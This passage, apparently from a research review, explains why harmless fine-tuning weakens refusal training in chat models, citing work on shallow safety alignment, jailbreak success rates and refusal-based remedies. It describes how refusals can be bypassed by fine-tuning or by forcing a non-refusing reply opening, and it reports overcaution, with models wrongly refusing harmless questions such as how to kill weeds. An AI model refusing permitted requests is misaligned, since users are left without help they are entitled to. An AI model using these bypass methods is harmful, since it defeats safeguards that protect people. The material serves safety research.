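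Forgetting is more plausible, and Schaffelder and Gatt propose it for the human-written answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction. Llama-3.1-8B's median perplexity was 7.0 on the human-written answers and 1.3 on its own. Learning to imitate the human-written answers therefore required a larger change, which may have overwritten the refusal training. Forgetting fits the results for plain requests but not those for jailbreaks. In the table's row for a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B trained on its own answers. This should have changed it very little, yet jailbreaks then succeeded 66.3% of the time instead of 38.0%.

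If forgetting is the cause, it can be very selective. After fine-tuning on Pandey and colleagues' harmless datasets, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was within 1.5 points of the original.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which might explain why refusals in particular are easy to lose. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing only how its replies begin. On harmful answers, the token probabilities of the chat and base models differed far more over the first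 few tokens than later on. Once a reply had got past its opening without a refusal, the chance of harmful content rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn how to refuse a harmful request after it has started to comply. Human-written example replies rarely start to comply and then refuse. Training on human feedback scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful one.

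Harmless fine-tuning data might undo safety training because it contains no refusals. Training on it makes a model more likely to start answering straight away, whatever the request, even if the model still recognises harm as well as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests, which is odds of 49 to 1. If fine-tuning cuts those odds by a factor of 7, the refusal rate falls to about 88%. If it cuts them by a factor of 49, the rate falls to 50%.

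This could also explain why it mattered so much on plain requests who wrote the training answers. Answers written by a chat model probably open much as Llama's own do, so training on them would barely change the odds of a refusal, while human-written answers may open quite differently. Measuring the probability of a refusal opening before and after each kind of fine-tuning could test this conjecture.

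When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They argue that shallow safety training probably also helps explain why harmless data can weaken refusals. They also report that limiting changes to the first tokens during fine-tuning helps preserve a model's refusals. This result supports their explanation better than the token-by-token comparison does, because they intervened on the supposed cause.

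*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence that a model can produce harmful text while still representing it as harmful. The researchers interrupted replies with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's activations at that point. The activations differed between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference became clearer as replies got longer. If this remains true after harmless fine-tuning, the model still represents harmful text as harmful but has stopped acting on that. Shallow training and forgetting could still both be involved, because a behaviour that depends on a few tokens may be the easiest kind to forget.

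### Mixing in examples of refusals

An early remedy was to include refusals in the fine-tuning data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained three base models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies. Without the safe replies, LLaMA-7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding a few hundred of these examples, or about 3%, made the models substantially safer, with no clear loss of general ability.

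Adding more safety examples did not always help. With 2,000 of them, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. It had apparently learned to treat certain words as a sign of harm, a shortcut like those that classifiers learn. The form of the examples also mattered, since models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

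Bianchi and colleagues started from base models and showed that a few hundred examples can add refusals. Their result doesn't show that the same number would preserve refusals when a chat model is fine-tuned further. They also tested direct requests, not jailbreaks. Most of their safe replies were refusals, and in the examples they print, the refusal comes in the first sentence. Qi and colleagues' argument implies that such examples may teach a model little more than how to begin a reply.

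Researchers have since tried to make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and the model often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples instead. This lowered the probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as much as standard training on pairs of better and worse replies did, based on the study's suppression score averaged over three models. Repeating Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison on models with shallow and deep refusals would show whether deeper refusals also survive harmless fine-tuning better.
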